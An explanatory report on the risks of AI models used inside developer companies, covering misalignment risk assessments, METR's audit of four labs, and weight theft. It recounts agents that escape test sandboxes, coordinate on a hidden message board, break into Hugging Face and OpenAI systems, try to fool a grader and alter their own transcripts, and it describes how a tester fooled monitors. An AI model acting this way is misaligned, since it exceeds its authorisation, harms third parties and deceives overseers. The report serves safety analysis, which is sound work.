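Anthropic assessed separately whether Mythos Preview would attempt each pathway to harm and whether it would succeed. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model would not try. Earlier Claude models had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals, none had been found in Mythos Preview during training or early internal use, and the model seemed too poor at concealment to have hidden them throughout. If it did try, Anthropic expected its monitoring to produce evidence of most egregious acts. It therefore judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous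 models".

The risk had risen even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. The model was more capable and somewhat better at acting covertly, and it did more work with less human involvement. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because the guide takes them on harder climbs.

A technical error also weakened the evidence. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the scoring software could see the model's private reasoning. That could have taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, but Anthropic did not know whether it had.

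Anthropic first said it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. Three days later, it narrowed the claim to an achievable path to significant improvement on the kinds of failure it had identified in Mythos Preview.

One argument for monitoring is that a misaligned model would probably misbehave more than once. Anthropic imagines a model with *n* good opportunities to misbehave that acts on each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it acts exactly once is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and for large *n* that chance is about 37%. The other 63% includes about 37% in which the model never acts and 26% in which it acts at least twice. But among models that do act, about 58% do so only once, and that share rises if *p* is lower.

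The calculation therefore provides little reassurance about rare misconduct, though a model that rarely misbehaves is also less dangerous. Single acts matter most when the damage can't be undone. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), on the earlier model Opus 4, was likewise less reassuring about one-off actions than about plans that require long and reliable concealment.

By August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The new assessment covered Model 2, an unreleased model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release the model, and that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete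 tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the central claim of the August report is that the models lack strong covert abilities. If that is true, finding no evidence of a hidden aim is fairly good evidence that there isn't one. Many of the report's other claims depend on this one and fail if it is false. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now, but is inclined to rate the overall risk as medium rather than low. The disagreement is hard to pin down because neither term is strictly defined here.

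### Redwood's case that risk reports miss misalignment that spreads

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* identifies a weakness in judging a model by tests done before its use. A model can pass those tests because its motives are benign at the time, and become misaligned later. An agent given an unusually ambitious task might adopt an ambitious goal of its own, which could spread to other agents.

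Redwood considers misalignment that develops during use the most plausible route in the near future to a model that consistently works against its developer. Unlike a model with a hidden aim from the start, a model that changes during use doesn't have to deceive its testers or keep its aim through training. Long-term goals may also spread between agents more than other faults do, because an agent that pursues such a goal benefits when others work towards it.

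This kind of spread has at least one public precedent. For a period, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X, which Redwood attributes to a trait that spread through the internet. But Grok spread a persona rather than a plan, and users could easily notice it. Redwood considers the dangerous version quite unlikely with current models, which are still too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

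Redwood found that Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview was the only safety document for a particular model that discussed this risk. Redwood largely agreed with Anthropic's analysis but found it ad hoc, because the report's later sections on overall risk never referred to it. Redwood wants Anthropic to add the spread of misalignment as a separate pathway and to assess whether a model's motives stay stable throughout its use. The August report added two pathways, which cover harm within rival AI developers and governments.

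Anthropic could reply that it has never seen a fault spread this way. Redwood answers that better planning and stealth are what would make spreading possible, so a clean record among weaker models is weak evidence about stronger ones. Redwood's argument is reasonable, but it could apply to almost any ability that models lack today. It is a better reason to test for the risk than to believe the risk is near.

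In a separate post, Redwood Research also questions how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would have caught a coherently misaligned model. Redwood does not consider the assessments critical yet, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On that view, the models' limited abilities are more reassuring than the tests of their motives, and that reassurance will shrink as the models improve.

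### A small bias in the training data

Imagine a model that writes training examples for its successor, including examples of how to judge whether a safeguard worked. In borderline cases it should say yes half the time, but it says yes 52% of the time. Nobody planned this, and no single example looks wrong. For the bias to persist, four checks have to fail:

1. People and filters miss it in the training data.
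2. The rest of the successor's training does not remove it.
3. The alignment assessment of the successor misses it.
4. Monitors and researchers miss it while the successor is in use.

A reviewer would need nearly 5,000 borderline examples with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias this small. Some traits leave no visible trace. Qureshi describes an experiment in which a model taught to prefer owls wrote apparently meaningless sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the researchers had filtered out references associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model.

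Anthropic's pathway on poisoned data covers only deliberate corruption. It excludes unplanned transfer of this kind, which Anthropic expects later safeguards to account for.

Suppose that each of four checks misses half of all biases. If the checks fail independently, a bias gets past all four about 6% of the time. But a bias that is hard for one check to find may be hard for all of them. Suppose instead that half of all biases are subtle, and each check misses 90% of them, while the rest are obvious, and each check misses 10%. Each check still misses half of all biases, but if the checks fail independently within each group, a bias now gets past all four about 33% of the time.

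| Generations the bias survives | Independent checks | Half of biases subtle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 14% |

Almost every bias that survives the first generation is subtle, and a subtle bias has a 66% chance of surviving each further generation. By the earlier formula for faults that pass from model to model, such a bias does about 2.9 times as much harm in total as in its first generation. In the earlier comparison, internal use became as bad as public use only at a 90% chance of survival, which would require each of the four checks to miss a subtle bias 97% of the time.

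The chance that a bias survives also rises if the biased model helps run the checks. If the assessment and the monitoring shared its bias and always missed it, a subtle bias would survive each generation 81% of the time, and its total harm would be about 5.3 times its first-generation harm. Adding one independent check that caught the bias half the time would cut the chance of survival to about 41% and the total harm to 1.7 times the first-generation harm.

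## What has been observed of models used inside companies

Direct evidence about internal models comes mainly from METR's examination of four companies in early 2026 and from the investigations that followed the break-in at Hugging Face that July. Several other companies and testers have since disclosed smaller incidents.

### METR's examination of four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its best internal models, the models' full reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, so it can repeat the assessment at regular intervals instead of waiting for the next model release.

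METR organised its findings around means, motive and opportunity: what harm agents could do, whether they might try, and whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the evidence on means, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own computers and working out how to imitate sunlight. On one benchmark, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the code, work that would take a person weeks. They were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent, both of which a rogue deployment needs once somebody starts looking for it.

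To assess motive, METR collected incidents from published safety documents, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It rated how far each agent had knowingly gone beyond its task and how much the agent had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely overreached or used deception to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

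METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so its finding about overreach doesn't depend on scenarios designed to provoke it. METR has now documented 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They are not a representative sample, so they don't show how often agents misbehave.

Opportunity depended largely on monitoring. The best models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors could read their reasoning. The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour. The METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but planned this out of their view. Had the monitors also covered the employee's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost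 immediately. A model that has to plan in writing cannot hide its planning in this way, so METR concluded that disabling the monitors would be very hard for current models.

These findings explain why METR thought agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a robust one. Agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. These limits are reassuring only if the company investigates, because a small deployment needs much less stealth when nobody is looking for it.

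METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the exercise without public notice before approving the use of its information, so outsiders cannot tell whether others began and left. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR also depends on good working relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers learn little about whether one of the four was much worse than the others. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. All these limits are more likely to have hidden bad news than good, so the worrying findings are more trustworthy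 than the reassuring ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

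| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file | Nobody is known to have noticed |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw signs of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | Agents probed OpenAI's research network | An alert went off, but on-call staff let the test continue |
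| 4–7 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service | OpenAI removed their access, repaired the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not yet understand what the first board had meant |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Some agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
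| 19 July | Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI's shutdown was under way | OpenAI found the connection, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Inside OpenAI, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

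OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and it concerned OpenAI's own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it learned that its own agents were probably responsible. The evidence included credentials in the agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced while responding to the intrusion.

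The delay is longer if counted from the early signs. The June alert came two weeks before the compromise, and the internal team's observation came more than six weeks before it. Much of the problem was that information did not reach the right people. The leaders who handled the early July crash did not realise that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. Outsiders had even less chance of intervening in time, which supports premise 4.

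The public learned about the intrusion within days because the victim was another company with its own security team. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's training data, no other company would have had anything to disclose. Known incidents may therefore underrepresent damage inside the developer, which is the kind premise 3 depends on.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee to study the agents' behaviour. Over six days at OpenAI, they worked with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI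 had launched.

Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of setting up the board, they could produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they believed that an automated grader would check how they had found the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

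The agents also tried to hide their cheating by altering the records of their own work. METR found successful, small-scale alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its monitors read. The agents deceived deliberately in pursuit of a test score, but this is little evidence that they had a lasting hidden aim.

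The incident OpenAI describes supports Redwood's concern that misalignment can spread during use. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began seeking access or information for the group. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated to attack Hugging Face because it had no authority to do so, but proceeded when another agent posted a go-ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Unlike in the Grok case, the agents shared a plan as well as a persona, though the plan concerned passing a test.

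On 19 July, a different internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's account does not suggest that the earlier agents left the material for another model, but such material can have much the same effect as the deliberate backdoors that worried Anthropic.

The group was close to being a rogue deployment in METR's sense. OpenAI had started the individual agents, but nobody had authorised their joint work, and the people in charge did not know about it. The group was about as robust as METR had predicted. The agents built a new message board within days of losing the old one, while nobody was looking for it. Once OpenAI investigated, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages within only hours. OpenAI did not find and shut down the last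 known version of the models involved until 29 July.

OpenAI set the scope of the METR investigation, which excluded the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could also redact private information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and METR says these agents were often unreliable. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR also knew that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and says this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

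### Unreleased capability, missing safeguards or the test itself

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, it described the main model as pre-release and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later, it clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. According to the August report, the prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

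The unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also used the message board, ran commands on a Hugging Face server and copied protected data. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the compromise, so unreleased capability only partly explains the attack. The actions of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents don't show that the model could have carried out the attack alone, because they could reuse what the prototype's agents had found.

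The prototype's training may have mattered more than its general ability. During part of that training, agents had unintended access to the internet and to each other. OpenAI found that probing beyond permitted limits and serious unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour, which made it more likely to recur.

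OpenAI ran the tests without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that it uses for customers, and their absence made a large difference. In later experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it had adopted by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

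Those results probably overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. Reducing the number of attackers also helps less when they share discoveries. For example, a hundredfold reduction would leave about 7 of the 700 attackers, but one of them might find a way in and tell the others. The safeguards would need to stop the attackers from communicating as well as block most of their attempts.

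The test encouraged the behaviour. The agents were asked to attack software, and some could reason for much longer than OpenAI's products allow. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders cannot tell how clearly it had set limits.

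But the behaviour began in tasks other than security tests. On 8 May, an agent that could not open the documents it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break through its restrictions to reach them. The agent that left the first note on 12 May was looking for a missing protein database. Both were training tasks, but they resemble ordinary office or laboratory work, where people also forget to share files.

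Axios reported in September that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face intrusion as a one-off because of the unusual testing and the controls OpenAI has since added. An investigator writing in a personal capacity called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The two views are compatible if the scale of the intrusion was unusual but the underlying behavior was not, as the events in May suggest. Three causes probably contributed: training produced a persistent, uninhibited model, the test gave it a reason to attack, and missing safeguards let it continue.

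### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

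In all four incidents, Claude was told that it was offline, but an outside testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude then broke into real organisations' systems. In one incident, Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

Anthropic took even longer than OpenAI to detect incidents. The fourth incident took place in January, about seven months before Anthropic found it. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed anything. In its August account of its security work, Anthropic acknowledged that the gap in its monitoring was worst for evaluations run by outside partners.

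These incidents are also only weak evidence that unreleased models behave worse. In the first three, only an unreleased research model stopped after recognising that its target was real. That may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic initially saw the incidents more as operational failures than as misalignment, largely because the models had described the internet as simulated, but it later withdrew that interpretation. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 generally still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, with the model interpreting evidence in ways that justify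 continuing. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task.

The correction is a reason not to take a model's stated beliefs at face value, including those in the Hugging Face transcripts. It also weakens METR's reassurance about monitoring. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A separate system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

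Similar behaviour occurs outside the developers' own tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its tests. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in pre-release testing.

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Axios' sources. The total includes failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. Among the exceptions, OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. The agents had also left messages for one another on small public sites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site, according to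 ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face intrusion was the most severe incident the company had seen.

The large total partly reflects how much the companies test. In one set of experiments, which used only tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 could not solve any other way, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Anthropic had found only four incidents of serious unauthorised access in a much wider search, so the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an incident.

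None of these totals shows that internal use is riskier than public use. To compare the two, researchers would have to search customers' agent runs in a similar way, use the same definition of an incident, and know the number of runs in each group. They would also have to count harms that such a search would miss, such as bad advice and fraud. The published cases show that serious harm can happen before release, but not how often, so they can't be used to estimate the rate in the formula for expected harm.

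### Whether test runs count as internal deployment

The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four incidents were harms of development under Kwon and Casper's definition, because the companies were only testing the models. A small number of OpenAI staff did use the prototype for research, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. METR's examination of the four companies is more directly about internal deployment, because it covered the agents that staff used for their work.

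The test incidents are still relevant, because internal deployment involves similar models, often on connected computer systems. In one respect they make internal deployment look more dangerous than it is, because staff normally use agents with more safeguards and rarely ask them to attack anything. OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents but did not extend that monitoring to these tests, and Anthropic had a similar gap, so both companies watched the agents that staff used for coding more closely than many of the agents in tests.

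In another respect, the incidents understate the danger. The agents in OpenAI's tests had few permissions and had to break into the systems they targeted, but staff may give an agent they use for work access from the start. If that agent behaved as recklessly as the ones in the tests, it could do some kinds of damage without breaking into anything, and its actions might look like ordinary work.

How the tests are classified also affects the comparison between internal and public use. OpenAI and Anthropic run security tests partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so some of the risk of testing GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.7 is attributable to offering those models to the public. That doesn't apply to OpenAI's prototype, which the company never planned to release. But if OpenAI had still run the test, banning staff from using the prototype for their work would not have prevented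 the intrusion.

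## Theft of model weights

A ban on internal use would not prevent theft, because a thief only needs access to a copy of the weights. People who argue against internal deployment often conflate possessing a model, using it internally and releasing it.

| | Main ways harm happens | What the developer can do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Thieves copy the weights | Secure or delete every copy | Copies already stolen |
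| Internal use | Staff or agents misuse their access | Stop the work and shut down the agents | The weights, and any changes already made |
| Release | Customers misuse the model, or rivals train on its answers | Withdraw the model | The weights, and any answers rivals have saved |

Stopping use of a model does not remove the risk that its weights will be stolen, so METR wanted companies to secure their weights before building more powerful models. For the same reason, Delaney and colleagues want companies to count the people who can access the weights of retired but highly capable models, as well as current ones.

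### What internal use adds

A model in use is easier to steal than one in storage. A company could keep its only copy on a disconnected drive in a vault, but it has to load the weights onto networked machines to run the model. Few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lock it away, though, and training already puts the weights on a large computing cluster. Internal use therefore adds to a risk of theft that began during training.

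How much internal deployment adds to the risk of theft depends on the kind of access staff have. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between sending requests to a model, fine-tuning it (giving it further training) and handling its weights. An employee who only sends requests can't copy the weights directly, so a company could double the number of staff who use a model this way without giving more people access to its weights. Researchers who modify models or work on the software that runs them may need much more access.

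Agents make these tiers less reliable. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a research cluster without authorization. A company that lists which employees may handle weights also needs to know what its agents could reach if they broke the rules.

Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. They don't explain why, but one good reason is that a company that releases a model usually keeps using it internally. The internal routes to the weights therefore remain, and the servers that run the model for customers add more.

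An unreleased model could be at greater risk of theft than a public one even if it is harder to steal, because its greater value may attract more attackers. If ten groups each have a 1% chance of stealing a public model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If thirty groups each have a 0.5% chance of stealing an unreleased model, the chance is about 14%. Secrecy lowers the risk, because thieves are less likely to pursue a model they have never heard of. METR acknowledged that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection.

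### Copying a model through its answers

Releasing a model lets rivals copy its abilities without stealing anything from the developer's computers. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The imitation may be weaker than the original, but making it requires only access to the public product.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models. According to the agencies, MeriTalk reports, the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. They targeted models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In April, the White House had accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses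 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Developers can make a model's answers less useful for training other models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary, describes two of Anthropic's defences. Customers see a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and a smaller model paraphrases much of what the main model writes between uses of its tools. When Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts, the defences clearly reduced how much skill those models gained at coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defences are not yet highly robust against attempts to get around them.

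Keeping a model internal is a much stronger defence, since outsiders can't train on answers they never see, but it only works if access stays internal. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which the contractors could access for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach any weights, but they could in principle have saved the model's answers for training.

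Blocking distillation also makes stealing weights more attractive. A rival that can copy most of what it wants through a public product has less reason to attempt a difficult theft. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it checks customers more carefully and makes its models harder to distil. Deploying a model only internally leaves rivals no public product to copy from, so it probably reduces copying by more than it reduces attempted theft.

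### What a thief gains

If someone steals the weights of a public model, the developer can no longer monitor or block their use of it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that once the thief has trained away the model's refusals, the unrestricted version could spread widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a stolen model to an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It adds that thieves wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

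If the stolen model is unreleased, the thief also gets abilities that nobody can buy. A state could use it to automate its own AI research, which would create a second internal deployment, possibly with no safeguards. How much the state gained would depend on its computing power, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on and research agents need many more chips for their experiments.

Selling access to a stolen model would probably be a poor business. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. Selling access might work if the public could not already use the model and it performed unusually well for its price. The more likely motives for stealing a frontier model are therefore research, espionage and attacks.

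Stolen training methods may matter as much as stolen weights. The weights give a thief one model, which gradually falls behind newer ones, while a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. METR included training methods, as algorithmic secrets, in its warning about theft. A thief who takes both can use the stolen model to develop the stolen methods further.

Methods are also much easier to smuggle out than weights. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could copy them in about 27 minutes. Limiting outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second would stretch that to 23 days. Under the same limit, a 100-kilobyte file of training code would get out in a tenth of a second, and an employee who remembers the method could take it without copying a file.

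Internal use probably adds more to the risk of stolen research than to the risk of stolen weights. An agent that helps with AI research has to read the company's code and experimental results, but it can do the work without handling a model's weights.

### What developers claim to defend against

RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known standard for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The standard defines five security levels, based on which attackers a company could probably stop. The summaries below follow *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

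| Level | What it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional attacks that involve moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Developers' commitments to protect their model weights varied widely in 2025 and 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some had committed to protecting them from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. Some commitments also depend on the results of a developer's own tests. In one policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer promises to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, "and eventually state-level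 actors", but only once it sees evidence that its models have certain dangerous abilities.

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers. Its current standard, ASL-3, is meant to protect weights against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. ai.rud.is reports that the standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such states. The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people for access to weights. It redacted the caveats it attached to six of them, so outsiders don't know which controls are weaker than they sound.

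Until 14 May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and described the revision as minor. Eight days later it announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place.

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet its own requirements. The new exclusion applied to any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase the policy did not explain. Greenblatt guessed that it applied to anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. Outsiders did not know how many employees this included. If it was only a handful, the change was small, but if it was most of the research staff, the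 standard no longer covered theft by the insiders with the best opportunity to steal a model.

The change matters for internal deployment because the more staff work closely with a model, the more of them the exclusion could cover. It also makes ASL-3 weaker than RAND's similarly named SL3, at least if SL3 requires protection against sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic now recommends stronger security for the industry than it claims to have achieved. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 policy recommends SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive. A company may be unable to reach such levels alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have, and that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years.

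In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target date for a major hardening of its systems against theft and sabotage is 1 July 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time models are that capable, but these dates could leave a gap of several months in which its weights would be unusually valuable and the hardening incomplete.

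Anthropic has built a prototype of how its main research systems would work if isolated from outside networks, and it plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Another prototype checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explains that such checks are needed because a thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary answers. Its method is meant to raise the time needed for covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

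### What thieves are known to have taken

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights as of December 2025, and the breaches disclosed in 2026 did not involve weight theft.

The contractors who reached Mythos Preview got access to the model but not its weights. In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that provides computing services for AI. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they took credentials, datasets and other AI-related data. In the second attack, they got in through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. A frontier developer that rents computing power from several providers could be exposed in the same way.

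The lack of publicly reported thefts is only moderately reassuring, because a state that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice or might not tell anyone. It is better evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and openly distributed it, since a widely circulated copy would be hard to hide.

### Whether theft counts against internal use

The risk of theft is mainly a reason to think that building frontier models is dangerous, rather than using them internally. If a developer trains a model that a hostile state could use for large-scale attacks, and can't stop that state from stealing it, the danger exists however much the developer's staff use the model. Better security, or delaying the model's training, would reduce that danger far more than a ban on internal use.

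The risk from theft differs less between internal and public use. An internal model is probably harder to steal than a public one and much harder to copy through its answers, but a successful thief gains more. That extra gain lasts only as long as the model is ahead of what the public can use. If a company releases a model after six weeks, a thief who steals it on the first day shares exclusive access with the developer for at most six weeks. If the company never releases it, the advantage lasts until someone else releases an equally good model.

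The risk of theft adds to the case against keeping a much stronger model internal for a long time, especially if agents with broad access use it for research. It adds little to the case against a few weeks of internal use before release, because the company would have to protect the same weights after release anyway.

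## What the public does not see when a capability stays internal

Keeping a model internal makes it harder to copy, but also denies access to people who would find its faults or prepare for its abilities. According to premise 4, those people then learn about problems too late to act.

### What release reveals

Customers find faults by accident because so many of them try different things. Suppose one user in 20,000 notices a particular fault in a given week. Among a million customers, about 50 would notice it in the first week. At a company with 5,000 staff, the first report would take about four weeks on average. Agents do much of the staff's work and may run into the fault sooner, but they may not report it.

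Researchers can test a public model and publish results that contradict the developer's. Software companies can use it to search their own code for weaknesses. Governments and voters can judge AI by a product they have used instead of relying on a company's description, which they may take for marketing.

Publicity can also make a developer change its behavior. Kwon and Casper write that companies often make meaningful improvements once a problem becomes visible. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers if a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Many researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy.

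The public learns little from a model's release about how the company uses it internally. A subscriber cannot tell how many copies of the model are writing training code or what permissions they have. Even if companies released every model on the day their staff got it, outsiders would know the models' capabilities but still could not see how the companies used them.

### Three tests of a warning sign

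A warning sign is evidence that reaches people who can act on it before serious harm happens. It need not be public, so a confidential report to a regulator qualifies if the regulator can act on it. Evidence that comes too late to prevent one harm may still be a warning sign for a later one.

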